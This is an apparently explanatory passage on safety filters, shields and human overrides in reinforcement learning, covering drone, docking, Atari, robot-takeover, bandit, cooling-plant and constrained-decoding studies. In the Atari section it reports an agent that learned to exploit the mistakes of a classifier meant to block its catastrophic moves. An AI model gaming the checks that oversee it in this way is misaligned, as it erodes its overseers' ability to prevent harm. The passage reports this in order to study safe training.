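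Researchers know this problem from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a worst-case bound for it. Let ε be the average share of steps on which the copy disagrees with the expert, measured in the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + ε · T².

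The bound also covers a filter added after training, if we treat the unfiltered policy as the expert and the filtered policy as the copy. If the filter has a 1% chance of changing the action at each step, it changes 0.2 actions on average over 20 steps, but the bound on the added cost is 0.01 × 20² = 4. Over 40 steps, the expected number of changes doubles to 0.4, and the bound quadruples to 16.

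The added cost reaches 4 only if the changes come at the start and nothing undoes them. An average chance of 1% per step over 20 steps could mean a 20% chance of a change on the first step and none afterwards. If that change ruins all 20 steps, the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the chance is 1% on every step and the damage is still irreversible, the expected cost is only about 2, because later changes ruin fewer steps.

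Stable systems accumulate much less deviation because they correct it over time. Suppose the policy and the car together shrink any deviation by 20% per step. A displacement of 1 falls to about 0.01 after 19 steps, and the deviations it causes add up to no more than 5, however long the drive. The expected total then grows in proportion to T instead of T². Even if the filter displaced the car by 1 on every step, the deviation would level off at 5, much like the observer's error in the section on control theory. If deviations instead grew by 20% per step, a single displacement of 1 would reach about 32 after 19 steps.

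### Chattering and stall points

A filter can also limit a policy's performance without leading it into unfamiliar states. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig attribute chattering to controllers being designed without considering the filter.

Suppose a car may travel at up to 1 metre per second. The policy always proposes to speed up by 0.3, but the filter brakes by 0.5 instead whenever the next speed would exceed the limit. From 0.9, the car slows to 0.4, speeds up to 0.7 and then 1.0, slows to 0.5, and so on. The filter intervenes on three of every eight steps, and the average speed is 0.65. A policy trained with this filter could have learned to hold its speed at 1.0.

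Projection would solve this problem by allowing an increase of 0.1 and then holding the speed steady. But projection can also chatter if the system has inertia, because making the smallest correction now may mean the filter has to brake hard later. Bejarano and colleagues used a predictive filter that can minimise its corrections over several steps at once. Planning over two steps instead of one reduced chattering for all their policies and needed little extra computation.

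Filters based on control barrier functions can cause the opposite problem, in which the system stops moving. Suppose a robot's action is its velocity, and its goal lies behind a round pillar. The policy always proposes to move straight toward the goal. At the pillar's surface, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the pillar and leaves the part that runs along it. If the robot arrives exactly on the line through the goal and the pillar's centre, the whole proposed velocity points into the pillar, so the filter reduces it to zero. On the next step, a deterministic policy without memory observes the same position and makes the same proposal, so the robot never moves again.

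A robot that arrives slightly to one side slides around the pillar. A wide, flat wall is worse because the part of the proposed action parallel to the wall moves the robot toward the point directly opposite the goal, where it stops. Nothing accumulates at that point, but the filter intervenes on every step. Training with the filter on could teach the policy to go around, since it would get no reward for standing still.

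### Adding a filter to a drone's policy

Bejarano and colleagues measured how much adding a filter after training lowers performance, and how much of that drop training can recover. They used PPO to train a policy to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, around a figure of eight in five seconds. Each of the 250 steps earned up to 1 point for staying close to the path. The drone also had to stay inside a box 5% smaller than the path, so it could not earn a perfect score without leaving the box.

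They tried every combination of three changes to training: running the filter, penalizing each correction in proportion to its squared size, and starting episodes only in states where the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version five times and tested it behind the filter from 100 starting points. The penalty and the safe starts both raised the return. The penalty also made the commands smoother, and the safe starts sped up learning. Running the filter almost eliminated violations during training. Using all three changes gave the highest return. Each training step then took five times as long, but the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

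The next table compares policies trained with all three changes to policies trained with none of them. Some policies in the second group received a fixed penalty for each violation. Jerkiness measures how fast the commands changed when the filter was on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
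| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

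Adding the filter to a policy trained without a filter or a penalty lowered its return from 222 to 200. Some loss was unavoidable because the filter keeps the drone away from the outermost parts of the path. But policies trained with the filter reached 214, which suggests that about 14 of the 22 points lost came from a mismatch that training with the filter can remove.

Training with a simple violation penalty and no filter recovered most of those points. With a penalty of 0.1, the return with the filter added after training was 210, and the remaining gap of 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. The penalty also removed most of the jerkiness. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discouraging the policy from approaching the limits, which the filter's correction penalty also does.

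The violation rates during training differ far more. The policies that trained behind the filter broke a constraint on about 0.22% of steps. These violations occurred only because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter always found a solution. Without a filter or a penalty, the rate was 82.8%. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, since the reward gave those policies no incentive to obey the constraints and the path led out of the box. Even so, the best violation penalty lowered the rate only to 67.0%, which would be unacceptable on a real drone.

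They then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie drone, with the filter on in every flight. The drone flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. They made five flights for each kind of training, and the maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
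| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

The best policy trained with the filter earned 20% more reward than the unpenalised policy trained without it, but only about 1.5% more than the penalised one, which also flew more smoothly. The gain over the unpenalised policy was larger than in the first simulation. Bejarano and colleagues suggest this is because the filter was more cautious on the real drone, where its model was less accurate. A more cautious filter changes more about the system the policy has to control.

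### Adding a filter to docking policies

Hamilton and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that covered both adding and removing a filter. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested every finished policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second and obey a speed limit that fell as it approached.

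They used PPO and SAC and compared five kinds of training: no filter, no filter with a penalty for violations, a filter, a filter with a penalty for interventions, and a filter with the executed action stored. The four filters combined two kinds of safe set, explicit and implicit, with two ways of intervening. Engineers specified the explicit sets in advance, while the software computed the implicit ones by simulating a fallback controller. Each filter either switched to the fallback controller or projected the action.

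Adding a filter had little effect on PPO policies that had trained with a violation penalty and no filter. In seven of the eight combinations of docking task and filter, the success rate changed by less than three percentage points. One projection filter altered an average of 135 actions in runs of 794 steps, yet success was 68% with it and 69% without. When changes are this frequent, the bound from imitation learning is far larger than the highest possible cost, so it places no useful limit on the cost. This kind of filter does little harm in docking because it mostly slows the spacecraft down, which the task also requires. Policies that had trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked more often with an added filter, in one case 73% of the time instead of 27%. The drone's filter did more harm because it kept the drone off the path it was supposed to follow.

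In the eighth combination, Hamilton and colleagues added an implicit projection filter to the penalised policies in three-dimensional docking. Success fell from 80% to 3%, and the filter intervened on every step. Policies trained with this filter also docked only 3% of the time. Their average return and average episode length were identical to four decimal places in all three kinds of filtered training, so the filter apparently determined the spacecraft's course whatever the policy proposed, leaving the policy no way to adapt.

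### Removing the filter

The optimality theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* covers only a policy that keeps its filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter. The table gives the share of successful dockings for PPO in the two-dimensional task, with arrows showing the change when the researchers removed the filter.

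| Filter | No filter or penalty in training, tested without filter | Filter in training | Filter and penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, fallback controller | 47% | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Explicit, projection | 37% | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Implicit, fallback controller | 27% | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Implicit, projection | 20% | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

Without a penalty, policies trained with three of the four filters mostly failed once the filter was removed. Whether a policy came to depend on its filter varied with the random seed. The penalty usually reduced the drop in performance, and in three-dimensional docking it prevented any noticeable drop for the three filters that worked.

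These averages are noisy. The four groups of agents in the first column all trained without a filter, apparently using the same procedure, yet their success rates range from 20% to 47%. The drops from above 90% are much larger than that spread. But the policies that had lost their filter did about as well as policies that had never had one. In this task, training behind a filter without a penalty made policies depend on the filter, but apparently did not make them worse than training without one.

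Without its filter, a policy can also become less safe even if it still completes its task. The unpenalised policies in the first row still docked 83% of the time, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of an average 230 steps. The penalised policies broke it about once in 700 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit filter with a fallback controller is the best one to train with. They suggest that it allows more varied experience because it doesn't intervene until the last moment, while projection steers the policy away from the boundary earlier. They also report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC, but their tables give only limited support for this. SAC rarely learned to dock, so its success rate could not fall much, but its return often dropped sharply. For example, SAC trained with the explicit projection filter and a penalty averaged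 a return of about 0 with the filter and −42 without it.

PPO agents that stored executed actions depended on the filter most clearly in the pendulum task. With the filter on, they kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps, with about 28 interventions, but without it they failed after 65 steps on average. The other PPO agents performed just as well without the filter, because by the end of training they never triggered it.

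In the drone experiment, the effect of removing the filter depended on the size of the penalty. At correction weights of 0.1 and 1, the return fell from more than 210 to 11 and 31, respectively. At weights of 10 and 100, the average return did not change, but at 10 the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights must have gone much worse. Policies at every weight broke constraints once the filter was off.

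### When penalties for blocked actions do not help

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a large penalty may not teach a policy to be safe on its own. They trained deep Q-learning agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the opponent crash. At each crossing, a shield estimated how likely each direction was to lead to a collision within about 15 steps, and masked the risky ones.

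In one set of experiments, the rewards encouraged agents to take risks by cutting off the opponent. The penalty for losing a game was 100 points. Some shields also updated the agent with a reward of −100 for every blocked direction, as if choosing it had lost the game. The researchers then played 1,000 games with each agent, with and without a shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
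|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The strict shield blocked any direction with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the permissive one blocked only those with more than a 50% risk. All the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. But when the agents ran without a shield after training, the one trained without a shield won the most games and had the fewest collisions. Adding a shield to that agent after training raised its wins nearly to the level of the others, so training with the shield gave little lasting advantage even when the shield stayed on. The table appears to report only one trained agent per row, so small differences may be due to chance.

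Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. The shielded agent was penalised for turns that might lead to a collision several moves later, but it never reached the positions just before a crash, where the unshielded agent also learned. The penalty made a risky turn less likely but did not teach the agent to recover from one. When it made one after the shield was removed, it had to escape a situation it had never practised.

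### Sudden and gradual removal

One way to provide that practice is to remove the shield gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe the full state and a shield that also worked by masking. REINFORCE agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that an unsafe action occasionally got through and the agent received the bad reward. In both cases, the agents kept learning until they had completed 5,000 episodes in total.

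| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

These are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode. Gradual removal has an advantage in the first column because the shield keeps blocking some actions while it fades. The second column is better evidence, and the gap there is about a hundredfold.

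Even the agents whose shield was suddenly removed ended up with half as many violations as those that never had one, which is the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the removal, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training. The grid tasks also gave unshielded agents little to learn from. In one of them, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. The shield let agents find the reward early, and they kept that knowledge after the shield was removed.

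### Dependence or inexperience

A policy that fails without its filter may rely on the filter's corrections, or it may have no experience of danger. If the filter works by replacing actions, runs with and without it are the same, apart from chance, until the policy proposes an action the filter would have changed. The failure therefore starts with an unsafe proposal in a state the policy could also have reached with the filter in place, which is a sign that the policy depends on the filter. After that, the system can enter states the filter always prevented, where the policy's inexperience can make the failure worse.

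The drone results help separate inexperience with violations from reliance on the filter. Raising the correction weight from 1 to 10 raised the average return without the filter from 31 to 211, but the share of training steps that violated the constraints stayed at 0.22%. The more heavily penalised policies had hardly any more experience of violations, so inexperience alone cannot explain why the less penalised ones failed. The less penalised policies must have been proposing actions that were harmless only because the filter corrected them.

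The Snake results suggest otherwise. A mask never corrects a choice, so those agents could not have learned that an unsafe action leads to a good outcome. Inexperience with the blocked actions and their consequences was enough to reduce wins from 870 to 698.

A more direct experiment would train one policy with a mask and another with a filter that replaces actions, allow both the same safe actions, and then remove the mask and the filter. Both policies would have equally little experience of danger, so a larger drop in the second policy's performance would be due to the corrections. Researchers could also start trained policies, without a filter, in risky states from which recovery is still possible. A policy that recovers but proposes unsafe actions in ordinary states depends on the filter, while one that proposes safe actions in ordinary states but fails to recover lacks experience of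 danger. Hamilton and colleagues compared the same policy with and without the filter, which detects the combined effect of dependence and inexperience but cannot separate them.

The easiest test is to count interventions while the filter is still on. If the filter never changes an action, removing it would make no difference under the same conditions. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it, and that earn more for holding it longer. The filter switches to a fallback controller when it predicts danger, and each switch incurs a 100-point penalty. The policy also observes whether the filter intervened on the previous step, so these changes are not silent.

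Haroon and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the filter to find out what it contributed. Those trained with it held their commands for longer, for example 0.308 seconds instead of 0.167 when balancing a pole on a cart. The comparison does not test what happens when the filter is removed from a trained policy. The policies trained without the filter were also trained without the penalty, so the comparison does not show which of the two mattered.

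The counts are more informative about dependence. On the cart, the filter intervened on only 0.04% of steps, which suggests that the policy hardly needed it. But when the researchers made the simulated cart and pole 30% lighter without retraining the policy, the rate rose to about 14%. A low count therefore shows independence only under the conditions of the test. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity, with almost no loss of performance at the normal mass.

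## Overrides by people and by plant equipment

A programmed filter usually applies the same rule at every step. A person who overrides a policy may react late, lose patience or see something the policy's sensors miss. Engineers may also revise the rules in a plant's control software from month to month. The same proposed action in the same situation can therefore be carried out one day and overridden the next.

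### Blocking dangerous moves in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block an agent's dangerous moves in three Atari games. They chose one kind of "catastrophe" for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

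For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. The penalty indicated that the move had been blocked, but not which move the game had executed. The team then trained a classifier to predict, from the screen and the proposed move, whether the person would have blocked it. The classifier took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

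Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

That was the second attempt at Road Runner. In the first, the agent eventually learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An agent can't exploit a fixed, exact limit in the same way, because no proposal can get past it.

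After mastering Pong, the agent still proposed about 1.2 catastrophic moves per 100 episodes. The rate fell to 0.3 when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when the policy also stopped choosing moves at random. They attribute the continued proposals to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from a mistake it no longer makes. Agents that received the penalty without being blocked also kept causing catastrophes. An override can therefore remain necessary even if the agent can tell from its reward each time it is overridden.

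Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophic move × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it proposed a catastrophic move only once in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days.

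Blocking can also change which mistakes the person sees. In Space Invaders, the agent started on the left. After the person blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

### What to learn from a takeover

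In robot training, a person often takes control for several steps, for example with a 3D mouse. The software records the person's commands, so the training algorithm can be given the exact timing of the override and the actions the robot executed. What the algorithm should learn from this data is less obvious.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the reward signal. The policy's last action before a takeover gets −1 and other steps get 0, so the algorithm needs no separate measure of success. This deliberately gives the policy an incentive to avoid takeovers, which is useful only if the robot has no way to avoid them except by doing the task well.

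The method relies on people being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. Luo and colleagues simulated a person who usually takes over when the policy's action is clearly worse than the person's own, according to a separate estimate of value. They compared this with takeovers at random times and with HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the corrections. The table shows the results with the least skilled simulated person for each task, on a scale where 100 corresponds to a reference expert.

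| Task | Person's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The timing of the takeovers evidently carried much of the information. The hopper's score of 75 with random takeovers is harder to explain this way, though that score varied widely between runs.

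Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_own) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the best possible value, V_own is the value of the person's own way of doing the task, and V_judge is the value of the policy the person uses as a standard. The person tolerates actions that are worse by up to δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from the person's choices or standard. The bound for imitation contains V_own but not V_judge. If V* is 10, V_own is 4, V_judge is 9 and the last term is 0.5, the bound is 1.5 for RLIF and 6.5 for imitation. The proof assumes that the person reacts to the quality of the current action.

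*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which keeps an ordinary reward for completing the task. The system stores the person's executed actions in both a demonstration dataset and a dataset of the robot's own experience, but stores the policy's actions only in the latter. Each training batch draws equally from both datasets, so corrections get extra weight. On tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, the policies reached a 100% success rate after 1 to 6 hours of training, compared with an average of about 50% for imitation learning.

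The same paper warns against long takeovers that end in success, because they make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. The critic probably learns to assign a high value to half-finished tasks because a person usually finishes them, even though the policy could not yet do so alone.

### When the error came earlier

A takeover may be due to an error several steps earlier. Suppose a robot grips a peg at a bad angle, carries it correctly to the hole and fails to insert it, and the person takes over five steps after the grip. RLIF gives the −1 to the last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth −0.59 at the grip. If a bad grip always leads to a takeover and a good one never does, a critic with enough data will attribute the penalty to the grip, because no later action changes the outcome. But a critic that learns from one step at a time lowers its estimate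 for the last action first, and robot training often has little data.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) found that people typically delay before overriding a policy. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in 24 training runs. Compared with the best available action, the policy's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. The difference was that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps before the takeovers.

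This also means the current state does not determine whether a person takes over. A robot that has just reached the hole and one that has been stuck there for several seconds may be in the same position, but the person is more likely to take over from the second. If the critic's inputs omit this history, the same action in the same state sometimes gets −1 and sometimes 0. The water-tank filter causes the same problem with its hidden timer.

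Teegavarapu and colleagues reward takeovers instead of penalising them, adding a bonus to each step under human control to guide the policy toward the person's corrections. With a single critic, this would be dangerous. A bonus of 0.5 would be worth 0.45 to the action just before the takeover, so the policy could learn to make the mistakes that bring help. They therefore train two critics. One learns only the task reward, and the other, which guides the policy, has the target

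task reward + bonus + γ × the task critic's estimate for the next step.

The bonus never enters the task critic's estimates, so earlier actions get no credit for it. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With only one critic, success fell as the bonus grew.

Judging every action in an episode by the episode's outcome causes a related error. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train robot policies with only one label per episode, success or failure. If a person takes over a failing attempt and it succeeds, the label also rewards the mistakes that made the takeover necessary, and if it still fails, the label penalises the person's corrections. Their method, HABC, applies the label only to what the policy does after the last takeover.

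| Method | Policy's steps before a takeover | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −1 for the last one | stored without a task reward |
| HIL-SERL | task reward | task reward, with extra weight in training |
| Q-OIL | task reward | task reward plus a bonus that cannot flow back |
| HABC | no success or failure label | examples to imitate, without a success or failure label |

All four methods need a record of when control switched. Fang and colleagues note that errors in this record would corrupt what their critic learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also labels each action as the person's or the policy's, and its algorithm uses the state to decide how much to imitate the person and how much to follow the critic.

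### How strong the robot evidence is

RLIF did well with simulated people who react to single bad actions. With a real operator, it took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a 100% success rate, and it also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train simulated robots on two tasks, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned within the allotted steps. The team's own method did, with fewer interventions. The low step limit may explain part of this difference.

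The team also built a simulated person who tends to take over when progress stalls. Tests with this simulated person ranked six algorithms in the same order as tests with real people, and more accurately than tests with a simulated person who reacts to single actions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test such methods without recruiting volunteers, but the comparison covered only six algorithms, and the team had tuned the simulated person on human data.

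On three two-armed tasks, HABC raised success rates from 36% to 60%, 44% to 78% and 12% to 22%. Further rounds of training raised them to 92%, 88% and 38%. With equal training budgets, HABC beat the methods that lacked its credit rule. But those methods also weighted their data differently, so the comparison does not show how much the credit rule contributed.

A falling number of takeovers is weak evidence that a policy has improved. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of steps under human control over the last five episodes. That share would fall if the policy improved or if the operator became more tolerant. In HIL-SERL, the operators deliberately intervened often at first and less later, so some of the decline comes from the training procedure.

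Another way to reduce human takeovers is to automate them. In tests on five tasks with a real robot arm, *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL and raised average success by 8.6%. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a backstop. The agent learns alongside the policy, so the override changes while the policy trains.

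A change of control can itself cause harm. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot hand jump to a different posture and perform worse afterwards.

### Recommendations that people do not follow

Statisticians study a simpler version of the problem in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns from the rewards, but its choices don't change any state. In *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016), the algorithm only recommends an option, such as a medical treatment, and then observes which option the patient took. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn, 2018) gives the examples of a doctor who overrules the algorithm and an advertising system that suppresses the selected advertisement.

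The algorithm can credit each outcome to the recommendation or to the action taken. Della Penna and colleagues give an example in which the treatment is harmful. Rich patients always take it, while poor patients take it only when the algorithm recommends it. Rich patients are healthier to begin with. All of them would do well without the treatment, but only 75% do well with it. Among poor patients, 50% would do well without it and 25% with it. Suppose there are 1,000 rich and 1,000 poor patients, and the algorithm recommends the treatment to a random half of the 2,000.

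| Patients | Recommendation | Action taken | Number | Number who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | treatment | treatment | 500 | 375 |
| Rich | no treatment | treatment | 500 | 375 |
| Poor | treatment | treatment | 500 | 125 |
| Poor | no treatment | no treatment | 500 | 250 |

The two ways of assigning credit rank the options in opposite orders:

| Credit goes to | Treatment | No treatment | Apparent winner |
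|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 875 of 1,500 (58%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | treatment |
| Recommendation | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 625 of 1,000 (62.5%) | no treatment |

Crediting the outcome to the action taken is misleading because the patients who took the treatment include all the rich ones, who were healthier anyway. The algorithm made its recommendations at random, so both groups in the last row contain equal numbers of rich and poor patients. More data would not correct this. The treatment will keep looking better than no treatment unless the algorithm recommends it to everyone.

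Della Penna and colleagues also consider a third rule, which counts only patients who followed the recommendation. Here it gives 50% for both options, so it does not distinguish between them.

If no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome, crediting the action is better. Suppose 70% of all patients do well with a treatment and 50% without it, but 20% always take it and another 20% never do, whatever is recommended. Then 66% of patients do well when the treatment is recommended and 54% when it isn't. An algorithm that credits recommendations would need roughly three times as many patients to detect the treatment's benefit as one that credits actions.

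Which case applies is not known in advance, so Della Penna and colleagues combine the rules. They run a separate bandit algorithm for each rule, and a fourth learns which to follow. They tested this in simulated trials of 10,000 patients, based on data from a real stroke trial. The combination saved 9.2 more lives per trial than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that used only recommendations, though the confidence intervals overlap. The original data did not always record what patients took instead of the assigned treatment, so the team had to make assumptions about this.

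*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) distinguishes learning what to recommend from learning what the treatment does. The warehouse robot's operator had no hidden information about the outcome, so which record was better depended only on whether the operator would stay. But if the person overriding a policy has such information, the algorithm can misjudge the effects of the executed actions even when they are recorded accurately.

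### Commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) documents overrides in two working plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops and flats. Every five minutes, the agent recommended up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The building management system checked whether these were safe and could change them before passing them to the equipment.

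Control could also return entirely to the plant's existing rule-based controller. This happened automatically if the agent violated a constraint by too much or found no permissible action. The research team and the plant's control company could each switch the agent off, and an operator then had to switch it back on.

For three months at each site, the agent and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change of control and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this as evidence from two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

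The trials show that a learned policy can save energy in a plant where other software may change its actions. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the management system changed a setting or by how much, so it is unclear whether those changes affected learning. They also do not say whether the training data contained the recommended settings or the executed ones. During the trials, engineers revised several times the software that turned the agent's recommendations into commands, so the relationship between the two changed.

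In one case, the agent learned to compensate for a consistent difference between two temperature sensors. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the water measured 43°F in the pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the pipe, and the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water there to exactly 45°F. Someone who saw only the recommendations might have wrongly concluded that the policy was trying to exceed its limit.

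Records from the existing controller were much less useful for learning. The team had about ten times as much data from it as from the agent, but the controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings. A model trained on this data often predicted energy use from the other measurements without using the settings. The team therefore trained only on the agent's data, which improved the model's predictions of how some settings affect energy use. An override that always responds to a situation the same way creates the same problem, because the records contain no other action for comparison.

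Ordinary operating logs also make it hard to isolate the effect of an override, because overrides tend to happen when something is already unusual, such as a heat wave or a faulty sensor. High energy use after an override may be due to the heat rather than the override. Overrides may become more frequent because the policy is pushing harder against its limits, but also because the weather has changed, the equipment has aged or someone has tightened the rules. Once the old controller takes over, the log no longer shows what the agent's actions would have led to. Recording both the recommended and the executed settings would at least show how far they differ. To find out whether hiding this difference does harm, engineers could train one agent on each kind of record and alternate the two agents in the same plant, as Luo and colleagues did with their agent and the old controller.

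## Language models whose output is altered

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a policy that takes the text so far as its state and gives each possible next token a probability. Software outside the model can forbid some tokens or change their probabilities before it draws one. The drawn token is added to the text the model reads at the next step, so the model always receives the executed action. But the text doesn't show whether the software forced a token or the model would have chosen it anyway.

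### Forbidding tokens one step at a time

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as valid code. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking, at each step, every token that would make a valid output impossible. This can badly distort the probabilities of whole outputs.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. If the model continues freely, it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. Valid outputs that start with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1, so only 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of valid outputs start with A. With a mask, the model still starts with A 90% of the time, because a valid ending remains possible, and the mask then forces it into an ending it would rarely have written.

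Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave this problem its standard form. To sample valid outputs in the right proportions, the probability of each next token v must be proportional to

P(v | text so far) · c(text so far, v),

where c is the probability that the model, continuing freely, reaches a valid ending. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. In one example, the model Mixtral-8x7B had to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time without a mask. Park and colleagues then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and then had to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that considers all 17 allowed strings equally likely. Masking produces 00000 half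 the time instead of once in 17.

The distortion can build up over a long output. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of α at some step, masking divides each of their probabilities by α. In the example with A and B, α is 0.01 after A, which turns the 0.009 into 0.9. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that these factors multiply from step to step, and that the damage is greatest where the model gave the allowed tokens little probability. Forcing an opening bracket that every valid output must contain does not change the odds between valid outputs, since it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The accumulation ends with the response, because masking does not change the model's parameters.

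An exact remedy is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, which in the example takes about nine attempts per valid output. For strict formats it can take far too many. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability each attempt lost to invalid continuations. If the invalid continuations after A show up at the next token, one output starting with A is enough to show that c is 0.01 there, and the next output starts with A only 8% of the time. Real text has far more branches, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the algorithm can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps a similar record of invalid beginnings, so attempts fail less often over time, but it discards invalid outputs, so its samples have the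 right distribution from the start.

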